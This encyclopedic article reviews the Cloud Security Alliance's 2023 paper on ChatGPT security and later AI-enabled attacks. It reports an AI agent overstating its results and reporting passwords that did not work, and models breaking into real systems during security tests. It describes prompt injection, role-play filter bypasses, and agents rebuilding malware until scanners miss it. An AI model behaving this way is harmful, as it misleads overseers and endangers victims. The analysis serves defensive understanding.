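# The Cloud Security Alliance's 2023 Paper "Security Implications of ChatGPT"

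## What the paper is and how it was written

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Implications of ChatGPT* is a white paper on what OpenAI's chatbot meant for computer security. It came out in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT, and was one of the first guides to the subject written by and for security practitioners. Its four topics are how attackers can use ChatGPT, how defenders can use it, how ChatGPT itself can be attacked, and how businesses can use it safely.

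The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that publishes guidance on the security of cloud computing, which means renting computing power and software over the internet. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *History*, Jim Reavis and Nils Puhlmann outlined its mission in November 2008, after Reavis spoke at a meeting of security executives in Las Vegas. Dozens of volunteers then worked on its first white paper for the 2009 RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry. CSA later produced a catalogue of security controls for cloud services, a certificate for individual practitioners, and a public registry of cloud providers' security practices. Much as with the first white paper, a group of staff and outside contributors wrote the ChatGPT paper quickly, and CSA launched it at an RSA Conference.

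The Cloud Security Alliance had some reason to hurry, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022 and many companies had no rules for it. In its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* of early May 2023, the security software company Tenable described a typical workplace where the business wanted to use ChatGPT, or already did, while the security team scrambled to work out what to allow. Businesses had only started to issue guidelines, Tenable noted in another edition, and they worried about where the data that employees typed in went.

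ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. During training, the program predicts the word that follows a stretch of text, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable next time. To answer a user's question, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process. Columbia University's *What Should We Expect From ChatGPT?* compares this to autocomplete. Further training makes the model treat a prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it, as an instruction to carry out. Because program code is also text, the model can write scripts in the same way. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

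In *ChatGPT的安全影响*, the Chinese edition of the paper, Seifried, Heide and colleagues (2023) explain what ChatGPT is by printing its own description of itself. They asked ChatGPT for this description on 8 March 2023, specifying a slightly technical audience.

### From blog post to release candidate

Reavis, CSA's chief executive, had proposed the paper on 31 January. In *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*, Reavis (2023) recalled a 2021 presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON, where researchers with the Singapore government showed how AI that anyone could rent online would improve phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The researchers' system was probably GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Reavis wrote that it was ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021.

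In Reavis's other, newer anecdote, a chief information security officer had asked ChatGPT to write a story for a security chief to tell the board of a financial technology company, and liked the result enough to send it to his own chief executive. The officer also shared some prompt injections, inputs that make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. They reminded Reavis of SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

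Reavis wanted a white paper "in short order" and named four dimensions for it:

1. how malicious actors can use ChatGPT for new and better attacks
2. how defenders can use it in their security programmes
3. how someone can attack it directly, so that it gives wrong or otherwise bad results
4. how a business can use it securely

He added that he had used ChatGPT to write a first version, and that he had said please before each request.

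It is hard to tell how much of that draft survived. The finished paper openly quotes a good deal of ChatGPT's prose in answers to the authors' questions, several of them dated 21 March 2023. ChatGPT may also have written one passage outside those answers, in which Seifried and colleagues recommend a set of benchmarks from Stanford University and expand CRFM as "Comprehensive Real-World Fine-tuning Model". CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, a research group. Language models are prone to inventing expansions like this, though a hurried human author could have guessed wrong too.

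The paper came out on 24 April 2023, twelve weeks after the blog post. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced it at the RSA Conference in San Francisco as a "release candidate", a version for use and comment before the publisher declares it final. In the same announcement, CSA asked for help with a roadmap for its work on AI. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT can rapidly build solutions for network defense* (2023) gives the date as 23 April, but CSA's own announcement is the better authority. The paper is 54 pages long, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *How ChatGPT Can Be Used in Cybersecurity* (2023), a blog post from that June.

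On its download page, however, the Cloud Security Alliance now gives 2 August 2023 as the release date and does not mention a revision. CSA most likely changed the paper's status in August without changing its text. The April version, from which OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT and Enabling Secure Enterprise Use* (2023) reprints long passages, ends with a discussion of Italy, whose data protection authority had halted ChatGPT on 31 March. The paper says the halt will end in late April if OpenAI meets the authority's conditions. An editor preparing a final version in August would probably have caught this outdated sentence, but it is still in the future tense in the Chinese edition, which CSA dates to November and which carries a notice calling the paper a candidate version. The Chinese translators may have worked from the April file, though, and in that case their edition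 cannot rule out small corrections to the English.

### Authors, translations and access

The Chinese edition lists ten authors: Kurt Seifried, Sean Heide, Bogdan Filip, Vishwas Manral, Lars Ruddigkeit, Walter Dula, Eric E. Cohen, Billy Toney, Supro Ghose and Marina Bregkou. Four of them worked for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). An older copy of CSA's download page lists Seifried as Chief Blockchain Officer, Heide as technical research director, Toney as manager of relations with local chapters and Bregkou as a research analyst. Manral had founded a security start-up. Ruddigkeit, whom the download page omits, has a Microsoft address in the Chinese edition, and the speaker list for *ChatGPT Security Implications*, a CSA panel by Yeoh, Bregg and colleagues, also places him at Microsoft. His affiliation is relevant because many of the paper's examples come from Microsoft products (Defender,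 Purview, Sentinel, Bing and the Azure cloud).

The paper's writers were mostly security people addressing their peers, and they said in the introduction that they would not go deeply into AI. They acknowledged that ChatGPT had competitors and that CSA could not predict which products would last. They chose ChatGPT because so many people were asking about it.

The paper covers Reavis's four dimensions in his order but at very different lengths. The Chinese edition has seven pages on attackers, seventeen on defenders, five on attacks on ChatGPT, and about three on business use, because a follow-up was meant to cover that subject.

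Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) chapters and volunteers translated the paper into at least three languages. CSA dates the Japanese version to 20 June 2023, the Korean to 9 August and the Chinese to 13 November. The Japanese translators therefore finished before the English version's official release date.

Reading the English original takes a CSA account. One member of an online forum for security professionals grumbled that CSA collects marketing data at the login, and thanked Caute_cautim, in *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) guide to ChatGPT*, for attaching copies. Several versions need no login:

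- CSA's English slides, which condense most of the paper
- the English passages at OODA Loop, which cover the advice to businesses, future attacks and the conclusion
- the complete Chinese text, on the website of CSA's Greater China branch
- the Korean and Chinese downloads on CSA's own site, which it offers without an account

### An intern and a network scanner

The slides titled *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) compare ChatGPT to "an intern, eager to assist but occasionally lacking domain-specific knowledge". Its information may be wrong or out of date, like an old answer on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Heide told Route Fifty that the model's information stopped in 2021 and that the potential for inaccuracy was "actually very high".

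"Security Implications of ChatGPT" notes that when ChatGPT summarises a text, it can put too much weight on one part, especially if the request is badly worded. ChatGPT can convert text to Base64, a simple scheme for writing data in 64 characters, but often fails to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or message. Base64 is probably easier for a language model because it replaces small groups of characters by a fixed rule, and examples of it are common in text from the internet. A hash function mixes the whole input through many rounds of exact arithmetic, and a plausible-looking guess at the result is worthless. Seifried and colleagues also found basic errors in code, such as Python scripts without the import lines they need to run. Ambiguous language caused problems too. Given "The ball wouldn't fit into the box, it was too small", a model may produce several different readings.

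"Security Implications of ChatGPT" compares ChatGPT to an intern, and therefore advises users to verify everything it produces and to use it to assist a person's work, never to replace the person. But an intern's supervisor has to know enough to spot mistakes, and some of the uses the paper recommends are for people who do not yet have that knowledge.

To put the alarm over ChatGPT in proportion, *Security Implications of ChatGPT* cites a 1995 program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote it to help administrators. According to the announcement *What SATAN Is* (1995), it looked for several common security problems on a network, reported them without exploiting them, and offered a tutorial on how to fix each one. It could also scan other people's systems. The *Oakland Tribune* likened its release to mailing automatic rifles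 to 5,000 random addresses, a line O'Reilly later quoted to advertise a book on the program. According to Time's *The Devil in the Network*, Farmer's bosses at the computer maker Silicon Graphics gave him an ultimatum when they learned of his plans, and by the following month he no longer worked there.

Seifried and colleagues recount that SATAN, a scanning tool that had frightened people, never became a widespread problem and grew into a commercial business. They add that the payment card industry's security standard came to require such scans at least every quarter.

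The best argument for releasing SATAN applies poorly to ChatGPT. Bill Cheswick, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, made that argument to Time in 1995 when he said, "The bad guys already have these tools". Publishing the program therefore mostly helped defenders, and every administrator who ran it and followed the tutorials left attackers with fewer weaknesses to find. But in 2022 few criminals had a machine that could write fluent, tailored messages in any quantity, and a defender fixes nothing by asking ChatGPT for a phishing email. SATAN also tested for a fixed list of weaknesses, whereas OpenAI kept replacing its models with more capable ones. The SATAN story is a fair warning against panic over a new tool, but it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT would turn out.

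### How the ratings work

The authors rated five ways attackers could use ChatGPT as low, medium or high risk. They wanted the ratings to help readers picture the current risk and its possible effect on a business, and they cautioned that the list was incomplete. A table at the end of the paper shows how grades for likelihood and impact combine into the risk rating.

Impact is the harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Low impact means harm on a small scale, medium means limited harm on a moderate scale, and high means direct harm on a large scale. Likelihood is defined, unusually, by how much expertise the attacker needs.

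| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: no advanced knowledge or special tools needed | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium: some expertise and special tools needed | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low: advanced knowledge needed, and no public tool or known weakness to build on | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Phishing has a high likelihood because anyone can ask ChatGPT for a convincing email, which puts it in the top row of the table. *Security Implications of ChatGPT* grades its impact as low, which selects the first column and gives the medium risk shown in the paper's slides. The paper gives no reason for this grade, although a medium impact would have made phishing a high risk. The ratings of the other four uses also fit the table.

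Defining likelihood by skill makes it easier to grade, since nobody in April 2023 had good figures on how often criminals used ChatGPT. But under this scheme, an attack that any beginner could carry out counts as highly likely even if hardly anyone attempts it, and one that a few expert groups carry out every day could count as unlikely.

The rating scheme is even less developed for defensive uses. Five of the thirteen have an effectiveness rating, four medium and one low, and the table gives no criteria for either grade. A heat map on the last page places these five beside the five attacker uses, under separate headings for malicious risk and the effectiveness of countermeasures. The two sets of ratings measure different things, so a medium effectiveness rating does not cancel out a medium risk rating.

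## How attackers could use ChatGPT, and how they could attack it

*Security Implications of ChatGPT* covers five ways attackers could use the chatbot. A high likelihood in its ratings means only that an attack is easy.

| Use | What the attacker gains | Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Knowledge of the services and software running on a target system | Medium | Low | High |
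| Foothold assistance | Help in getting a first unauthorized access to a system | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reconnaissance | Information about a target before the attack | Low | Medium | Low |
| Phishing | Convincing fraudulent emails | Medium | Low | High |
| Polymorphic code | Malicious code that changes its form while doing the same thing, so that scanners miss it | High | High | Medium |

### The paper's examples

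The enumeration example starts with a scan by Nmap, a common tool that finds which ports (numbered channels) on a computer accept connections. The scan found a web server called JRun on port 8500. ChatGPT correctly linked this combination to Adobe ColdFusion, a platform for web applications, and explained how to reach its administration page and what default login to expect. A search engine would have found much the same information in a few minutes, so the low impact rating seems fair for this example.

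To test foothold assistance, the authors gave ChatGPT code samples and asked it to find weaknesses. They write that it accurately located a file inclusion flaw, which lets an attacker make a server load a file of the attacker's choosing, in a sample of more than 100 lines. But in the answer they print, ChatGPT gives that name to a line that it describes as running whatever the user sends as program code, which is a different and usually worse flaw.

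A shorter code sample in *Security Implications of ChatGPT* is even weaker evidence that ChatGPT can find vulnerabilities. In a comment in the printed code, the programmer states that the code is vulnerable to remote code execution, which means an outsider can run commands on the server. ChatGPT reported remote code execution. If the authors included the comments when they gave ChatGPT the code, they had already told it the answer.

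The reconnaissance example uses Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and could search the web. The chatbot listed banks in Kansas and their web domains in a format that a spreadsheet can open, then listed the banks' executives. If it could not find a bank's head of information security, it could suggest people in related positions.

This example does not fit its rating. A low likelihood implies that the attack requires advanced knowledge, but anyone with a browser could have made these requests. The likelihood should have been high, which together with the medium impact would make reconnaissance a high risk. The rating may refer to more technical reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network directly. That takes some skill, though Nmap and similar tools are free.

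The line between reconnaissance and enumeration is also unclear. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" lists port scanning as a form of reconnaissance but illustrates enumeration with a port scan, so a company using the ratings to set priorities could grade the same scan as low or medium risk. Phishing has the same problem, because it has its own rating but also appears as a way to gather information during reconnaissance.

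"Security Implications of ChatGPT" gives no worked example of phishing. It argues that spelling and grammar mistakes no longer reveal a fraudulent email, and that AI can add personal details suited to the recipient. It recommends staff training, email filters and strong authentication.

Polymorphic code is the only use that "Security Implications of ChatGPT" rates as high risk. The paper relies on research by the security company CyberArk, which had used ChatGPT to produce such code. The paper's example is malicious code that hides inside another running program. The code has to attach itself to the program, insert its own instructions, and start a new thread, a separate line of execution, to run them. Each of these three steps has two available methods, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations with the same result.

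An antivirus company could soon handle eight variants by adding eight patterns to its scanner, but five methods for each of the three steps would give 125 combinations. A language model can also write the same method in many different ways, which may be enough to defeat a scanner that looks for exact patterns. A scanner that monitors what programs do would detect the variants more easily, because they all go through the same three steps. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" adds that OpenAI was making it harder to get such code out of ChatGPT.

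### What attackers have done since

In all these examples, a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do next. By September 2025, one group of attackers had an AI model do most of that work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step.

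GTG-1002's human operators picked the targets and hid the purpose of the work from Claude. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, catalogued hundreds of services, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based partly on the pace of the requests, which reached several per second.

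The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude. Claude often overstated its results, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its output, much as the paper had advised honest users to do.

This operation combined reconnaissance, enumeration and foothold assistance, which the paper had rated low, medium and medium respectively. Building the system around Claude took skill and money, so a medium likelihood for foothold assistance was still defensible in 2025, but it was much harder to defend a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that lone criminals and hacktivists now work in the same way, and that anyone can download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the necessary software.

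Once a public tool supplies the skill, likelihood rises to high and, under the paper's table, foothold assistance becomes a high risk. Enumeration remains a medium risk if its impact is still low, but a low impact rating fits a person looking up one server at a time better than an agent that catalogues hundreds of services and then attacks them.

Models can also find much more serious flaws than those in the paper's short samples. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says the model can turn previously unknown ones into working attacks. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 hacking cases used Anthropic models weaker than Mythos Preview.

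The high rating for polymorphic code has held up best. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts, 560, had used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The figures cover only those users of one company whose activity it could reconstruct in detail, so they are a poor guide to crime in general. They do suggest the CSA was right to worry about malware that scanners miss.

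Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that went well beyond the eight variants. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and modified and rebuilt it until none did. For defenders, the effect is much the same as with polymorphic code, although strictly polymorphic code rewrites itself and here the agents did the rewriting. Getting around a new detection rule used to take attackers days or weeks, and an automated loop like this one removes most of that work.

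The same group's attacks show that low was the wrong impact grade for phishing. Its agents researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims, while the human operators mainly adjusted the instructions. One campaign stole access to cloud email accounts and led to the theft of mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. That is at least a medium impact, which is enough to make phishing a high risk.

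In a forecast for the period to 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre said AI made attackers more capable at reconnaissance and at social engineering, the manipulation of people through phishing and similar tricks. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" had rated reconnaissance lowest among attackers' uses of ChatGPT.

Guru and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the method of rating likelihood by skill. They scored how dangerous each banned account was and found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score. The attackers behind the most dangerous accounts stood out because they used AI for hands-on work inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, although better detection may explain part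 of the rise.

In early November 2026, officials still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The frameworks are faster and more exhaustive than human attackers, but the NCSC said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

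That assessment supports the Cloud Security Alliance paper's calm tone and its comparison with the SATAN scanner, but the assessment may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC followed it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers who get such models will depend less on victims neglecting basic security.

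*Security Implications of ChatGPT* does not anticipate models that act on their own. It comes closest in its slides, where a bullet point under foothold assistance reads "Automating vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but the example beneath it is a person pasting code into a chat window. The paper also does not consider that a model might break into a system without an attacker behind it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports several such cases from the summer of 2026, in which models made by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got through to real systems while undergoing security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

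### ChatGPT as a target

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, when a company's program uses ChatGPT to summarise a customer's letter, it sends the company's instructions and the letter together. If the letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. *Security Implications of ChatGPT* traces this weakness to the von Neumann architecture, an old computer design that keeps programs and data in the same memory.

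"Security Implications of ChatGPT" offers two defences but expresses doubts about both. One is to mark off the data, for example by formatting it as a block of code. An attacker can defeat this by writing the marker that ends the block into the data and adding new instructions after it. The other is to put the data last, after a sentence telling the model that what follows is data and contains no instructions. But the model has to interpret that sentence like any other text, and the attacker's text may contradict it.

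Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, but programmers found a much more reliable solution. A program can send the database a command with blanks in it and supply the user's text separately, so the database never reads that text as part of the command. A language model has no separate input for data, because it distinguishes instructions from data using the text itself.

Much of the paper's discussion of malicious prompts is actually about users who get past ChatGPT's content filters by asking it to play a role.

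The authors then follow a conversation with ChatGPT through four points at which someone could interfere:

- **Connection.** The user may open a fake ChatGPT app that installs malware or steals information.
- **Session.** An attacker may intercept the user's choice of a new or an earlier conversation, so that ChatGPT works from an altered history or loses part of it.
- **Input.** Malware on the user's computer, or someone positioned between the user and OpenAI, may read, change or delay what the user types.
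- **Response.** An attacker may read ChatGPT's answer on its way back or alter it before the user relies on it.

Nearly all of this would apply equally to a bank's website or a webmail service, and the usual remedies are encrypted connections, strong authentication and a check that the site is genuine. Fake apps were a real problem at the time. Tampering with a session or a response is less likely, since an attacker would first have to break the encryption or take over the user's device, and could then do more serious harm than altering a chat. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" mentions injection attacks in its summary of the input stage, but its detailed account of that stage is about interception.

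Their predictions are more specific to language models. In the English text reprinted by OODA Loop, they list five kinds of attack that they expect to cause trouble:

1. prompt injection that makes a model reveal internal systems, data sources or APIs, the interfaces through which programs talk to each other
2. prompts that cause very long replies or endless loops, until the service has used up its tokens, the small units of text by which providers measure and charge for use
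3. prompt injection that makes a chatbot answer questions its provider does not want it to answer, such as a product support bot used for other topics
4. prompts that produce legally sensitive output, such as libel
5. attacks that insert data into a model's training, which might be impossible to remove afterwards without costly retraining

The third of these is mostly a nuisance, but the first has become more serious as companies connect models to their own systems. As the second predicted, a victim's paid access to a model is worth attacking, but criminals have found a more profitable way to do it. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, extortionists stole companies' keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner of a stolen key may pay for the attack and appear to be its source.

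In most of these scenarios the attacker is the person typing. The paper does not discuss instructions hidden in content that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, although Greshake and colleagues had described this attack two months earlier, in February 2023. The user in such an attack is innocent and may never see the instructions, and the attacker needs no access to the user's account. The paper comes close to the idea when it warns that data could contain instructions, but it recommends ChatGPT for summarising web pages without mentioning that a page could contain them.

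The omission matters more now than it did in 2023. ChatGPT could then do little except write text, so a successful prompt injection usually produced a bad answer. Today, an injection can make an agent with access to email, files and a command line send the files to the attacker. By September 2026, Anthropic was listing prompt injection among the routine methods of opportunistic criminals, along with scanning for unpatched devices and searching public code for passwords. The targets it named were LiteLLM, software that passes a company's requests on to different AI models, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

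## How defenders could use ChatGPT, and how a business could use it safely

*Security Implications of ChatGPT* describes thirteen ways defenders could use ChatGPT, and most include a prompt and ChatGPT's answer. CSA's download page advertises them as "over a dozen specific use cases."

| Group | Use | Example | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating queries and scripts | Generating security queries | Logins after a phishing email | Not rated |
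| | Translating them | The same query in SQL, a common database language | Not rated |
| | Creating scripts and translating between programming languages | Downloading and reading a vulnerability record | Low |
| | Creating threat-hunting queries | Rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns | Medium |
| Explaining | Turning code into plain English | A script that handles file uploads | Not rated |
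| | Explaining patches and change logs | Release notes for Corda, a shared-ledger platform | Medium |
| | Explaining scripts and configuration files | The settings of a file-transfer service | Medium |
| Finding flaws in code | Filtering flaws out of new code | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | Not rated |
| | Scanning code for vulnerabilities | The upload script again | Not rated |
| | Fuzzing and code testing | The upload script again | Medium |
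| Advice, alerts and detection | Finding solutions to security problems | Stopping uploads to OneDrive | Not rated |
| | Handling alerts | Microsoft Sentinel | Not rated |
| | Detecting AI-written text | OpenAI's classifier | Not rated |

Five of the thirteen examples depend on Microsoft products, counting GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A company with other security tools can use the ideas but would need different steps.

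The low rating for scripts seems inconsistent with the medium rating for threat-hunting queries, since both involve writing a short piece of code. In the script example, ChatGPT wrote a program to download a record from CSA's vulnerability database and pick out the affected versions of Linux. The program worked after some adjustment, and ChatGPT then rewrote it in Python. The YARA example went worse, despite the higher rating. The rule was supposed to find a file by its hash, but ChatGPT supplied a template with a note that the rule matches the hash in a file's contents. If the note is right, the rule is useless for this purpose, because a file practically never contains its own hash. A search for malware would instead find files that list the malware's hash.

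### A query after a phishing email

The most realistic example in *Security Implications of ChatGPT* starts after a phishing campaign has reached several employees. The company knows who opened the email, but not whether anyone also ran the code that steals passwords. The authors asked ChatGPT for a search in Microsoft 365 Defender, which keeps records of a company's emails and devices. The query works in four steps:

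1. Find the emails that Defender has already identified as malicious.
2. Match their recipients with the record of logins on the company's devices.
3. Keep only the logins in the 30 minutes after the email arrived.
4. Show the ten most recent.

Writing this query by hand requires knowing Microsoft's query language, KQL, and the names of the right tables. ChatGPT produced it from one sentence, which can save time during an incident, as "Security Implications of ChatGPT" says.

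An analyst would still need to correct the query and know its limits. According to ChatGPT's explanation, the query matches records on a field called UserPrincipalName, but Microsoft's table of device logins identifies people by account name, so the search would probably fail. The limit of ten also applies to all the recipients together, so if 50 of them logged in within half an hour, 40 would be missing from the result. The table covers only logins on company devices, so the search would miss a thief who used a stolen password to open a cloud mailbox from their own computer, and an empty result would be weak evidence that no account had been compromised.

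The request was also easy. It closely follows the description of a sample query in Microsoft's documentation, which ChatGPT may well have seen in training.

In the next example, the company's system does not support KQL, so a defender asks ChatGPT to translate the query into SQL. This is a sensible use of a language model, but translating the grammar is not enough, because another system will have different names for its tables and fields, and someone has to supply them.

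### Explanations

ChatGPT did better on a question about T1059.001, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Security tools often show such codes without explaining them. ChatGPT correctly said that the code stands for the malicious use of PowerShell, a tool for administering Windows, and it gave a working link to the catalogue, so a reader could check the answer in seconds.

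ChatGPT's advice on preventing such attacks was more mixed. It recommended limiting users' privileges and logging PowerShell commands, which are both good ideas. It also recommended PowerShell's execution policy, a setting that controls which scripts may run, as an effective barrier against untrusted scripts. Microsoft does not regard that setting as a security boundary, and an attacker can often switch it off with one command-line option. The paper endorsed the recommendation and linked it to zero trust, the principle of trusting no user or device by default.

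For the configuration example, ChatGPT explained the settings of rsync, a program that copies files between computers. The paper found every line of the explanation correct. When asked whether an attacker could delete files on the server, ChatGPT warned that the service ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. Running as root is a real weakness, but the settings also made the shared folder read-only, so an ordinary user of the service could not delete anything. An attacker would have to take over the service itself. ChatGPT also suggested a separate account with permission to read and write the files. The paper called ChatGPT's advice reliable, although permission to read the files would have been enough.

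#### The Corda release notes

Administrators spend a lot of time reading change logs to find out whether an update fixes a security problem. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" says that ChatGPT can easily summarise web pages, and uses the release notes for Corda Enterprise 4.9 as an example. Given the address of the notes, ChatGPT replied that the release fixed several security issues, including a possible way to run code remotely through untrusted data. It also listed library upgrades, safer network messaging and new access control policies.

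ChatGPT probably never had access to the page. The ordinary version could not open web addresses in March 2023, and OpenAI only began to test a browsing add-on with a small group of users on 23 March. The notes could not have been in the model's training data either, because that data ended in 2021 and the company R3 announced the release in March 2022, in *Corda 4.9 has arrived*. The address contains the words "corda", "enterprise" and "release-notes", which is enough for a language model to write a plausible list.

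Some of that list may be true by luck. R3's *Corda Community Edition 4.9 release notes*, for the free version of the same software, mention an upgrade to a more secure library and a later patch that closed a possible weakness in how Corda handles incoming data. They also mention protection against denial-of-service attacks and the removal of a command shell for better security, neither of which ChatGPT listed. The Enterprise edition has its own notes, so these differences do not prove that ChatGPT invented its answer, but they show why an administrator should paste the notes into the chat for ChatGPT to work from and then check the answer against the original.

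### Finding flaws in code

Three of the uses help programmers find mistakes before attackers do. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had just received a filter that blocks insecure suggestions such as passwords written into the code. The paper demonstrates the other two uses by giving ChatGPT a short upload script in PHP, a language for websites. An attacker can use ChatGPT to examine code in the same way, but a defender has the advantage of being able to change the code.

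The upload script comes from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable code, where it is called WishList.php. It is supposed to accept a file only if its name is on a list of the numbers from 1 to 24. But before version 8, PHP compared text with numbers by looking only at the digits at the start of the text. A file called "5backdoor.php" therefore counts as 5 and is accepted, and the attacker may then be able to run it on the server.

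ChatGPT missed this. It reported four problems: no check on the file type, unsafe file names, no size limit and unchecked input. Its example of a dangerous name was "../../evil.php", which the script would reject because the name does not begin with a digit. Elsewhere in *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, ChatGPT explained the same script in plain English and correctly described the list of permitted names, but it did not take the list into account when it looked for flaws. Its advice would still have worked, since a programmer who allowed only certain file types or gave each upload a new name, as ChatGPT suggested, would have fixed the flaw without learning what it was.

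Fuzzing means feeding a program many strange inputs to see which make it fail. When asked to do this, ChatGPT replied that it could not, because fuzzing requires special software. It recommended a suitable program for PHP and suggested testing different file names, types and contents. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" still rated this use medium, on the grounds that the answer gives a beginner somewhere to start and that other tools would soon work with systems like ChatGPT.

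The section links to better support for the rating than the printed chat: CodaMOSA, a research system that combined an ordinary test generator with one of OpenAI's models. When the generator stopped reaching new parts of a program, the system asked the model for new tests. The paper does not explain this, and above the link the Chinese edition has only an unfinished line in English: "ChatGPT fuzzing code, potentially logic errors as well -".

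#### The end of Codex

Three of the paper's headings pair ChatGPT with Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing code. *Security Implications of ChatGPT* predicts that Codex models will become a standard part of vulnerability scanners. But OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut Codex down three days later, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. The programmer Willison (2023) complained about the short notice in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* on 21 March, the same date as two of the paper's Codex examples. OpenAI's email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, gave progress in its newer GPT-3.5 models as the reason.

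"Security Implications of ChatGPT" came out a month after OpenAI announced Codex's retirement, which left time to notice the mistake. The paper used the ChatGPT website for its requests, and the site did not depend on Codex, so the mistake did little harm. Codex also stayed online past its scheduled retirement. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records that one of the Codex models failed for fifteen minutes on 2 June, so it must still have been running. OpenAI later reused the Codex name for a new generation of coding models.

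#### AI that finds and fixes flaws

"Security Implications of ChatGPT" predicted that language models would work together with testing tools, and this prediction has held up well. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems from seven teams had to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. In the same month, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities found by its AI agent, Big Sleep.

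Unlike ChatGPT in 2023, these systems can run the program and see whether an input makes it fail. The DARPA contestants could also test whether a repair worked. Such a system can test and reject a wrong guess like "../../evil.php" in a few seconds, but a person reading ChatGPT's answer has to find the mistake unaided.

By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, far more than the DARPA contestants. But a flaw is still dangerous until someone has written a patch and users have installed it. DARPA's figure of 43 patches is therefore more encouraging than a large number of discoveries, though a contest does not include the slow work of getting thousands of companies to update.

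### Advice, alerts and AI-written text

*Security Implications of ChatGPT* illustrates security advice with a beginner who wants to keep confidential documents out of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. The beginner knows that Microsoft Purview can classify documents and asks whether it can also block the uploads. ChatGPT says no and suggests other Microsoft products. It then gives instructions for one of them, Defender, which are to tick an option to block OneDrive uploads in three different places. This would block every upload, confidential or not. When the beginner asks about combining Purview and Defender, ChatGPT says that Purview can label the sensitive documents and Defender can block only those.

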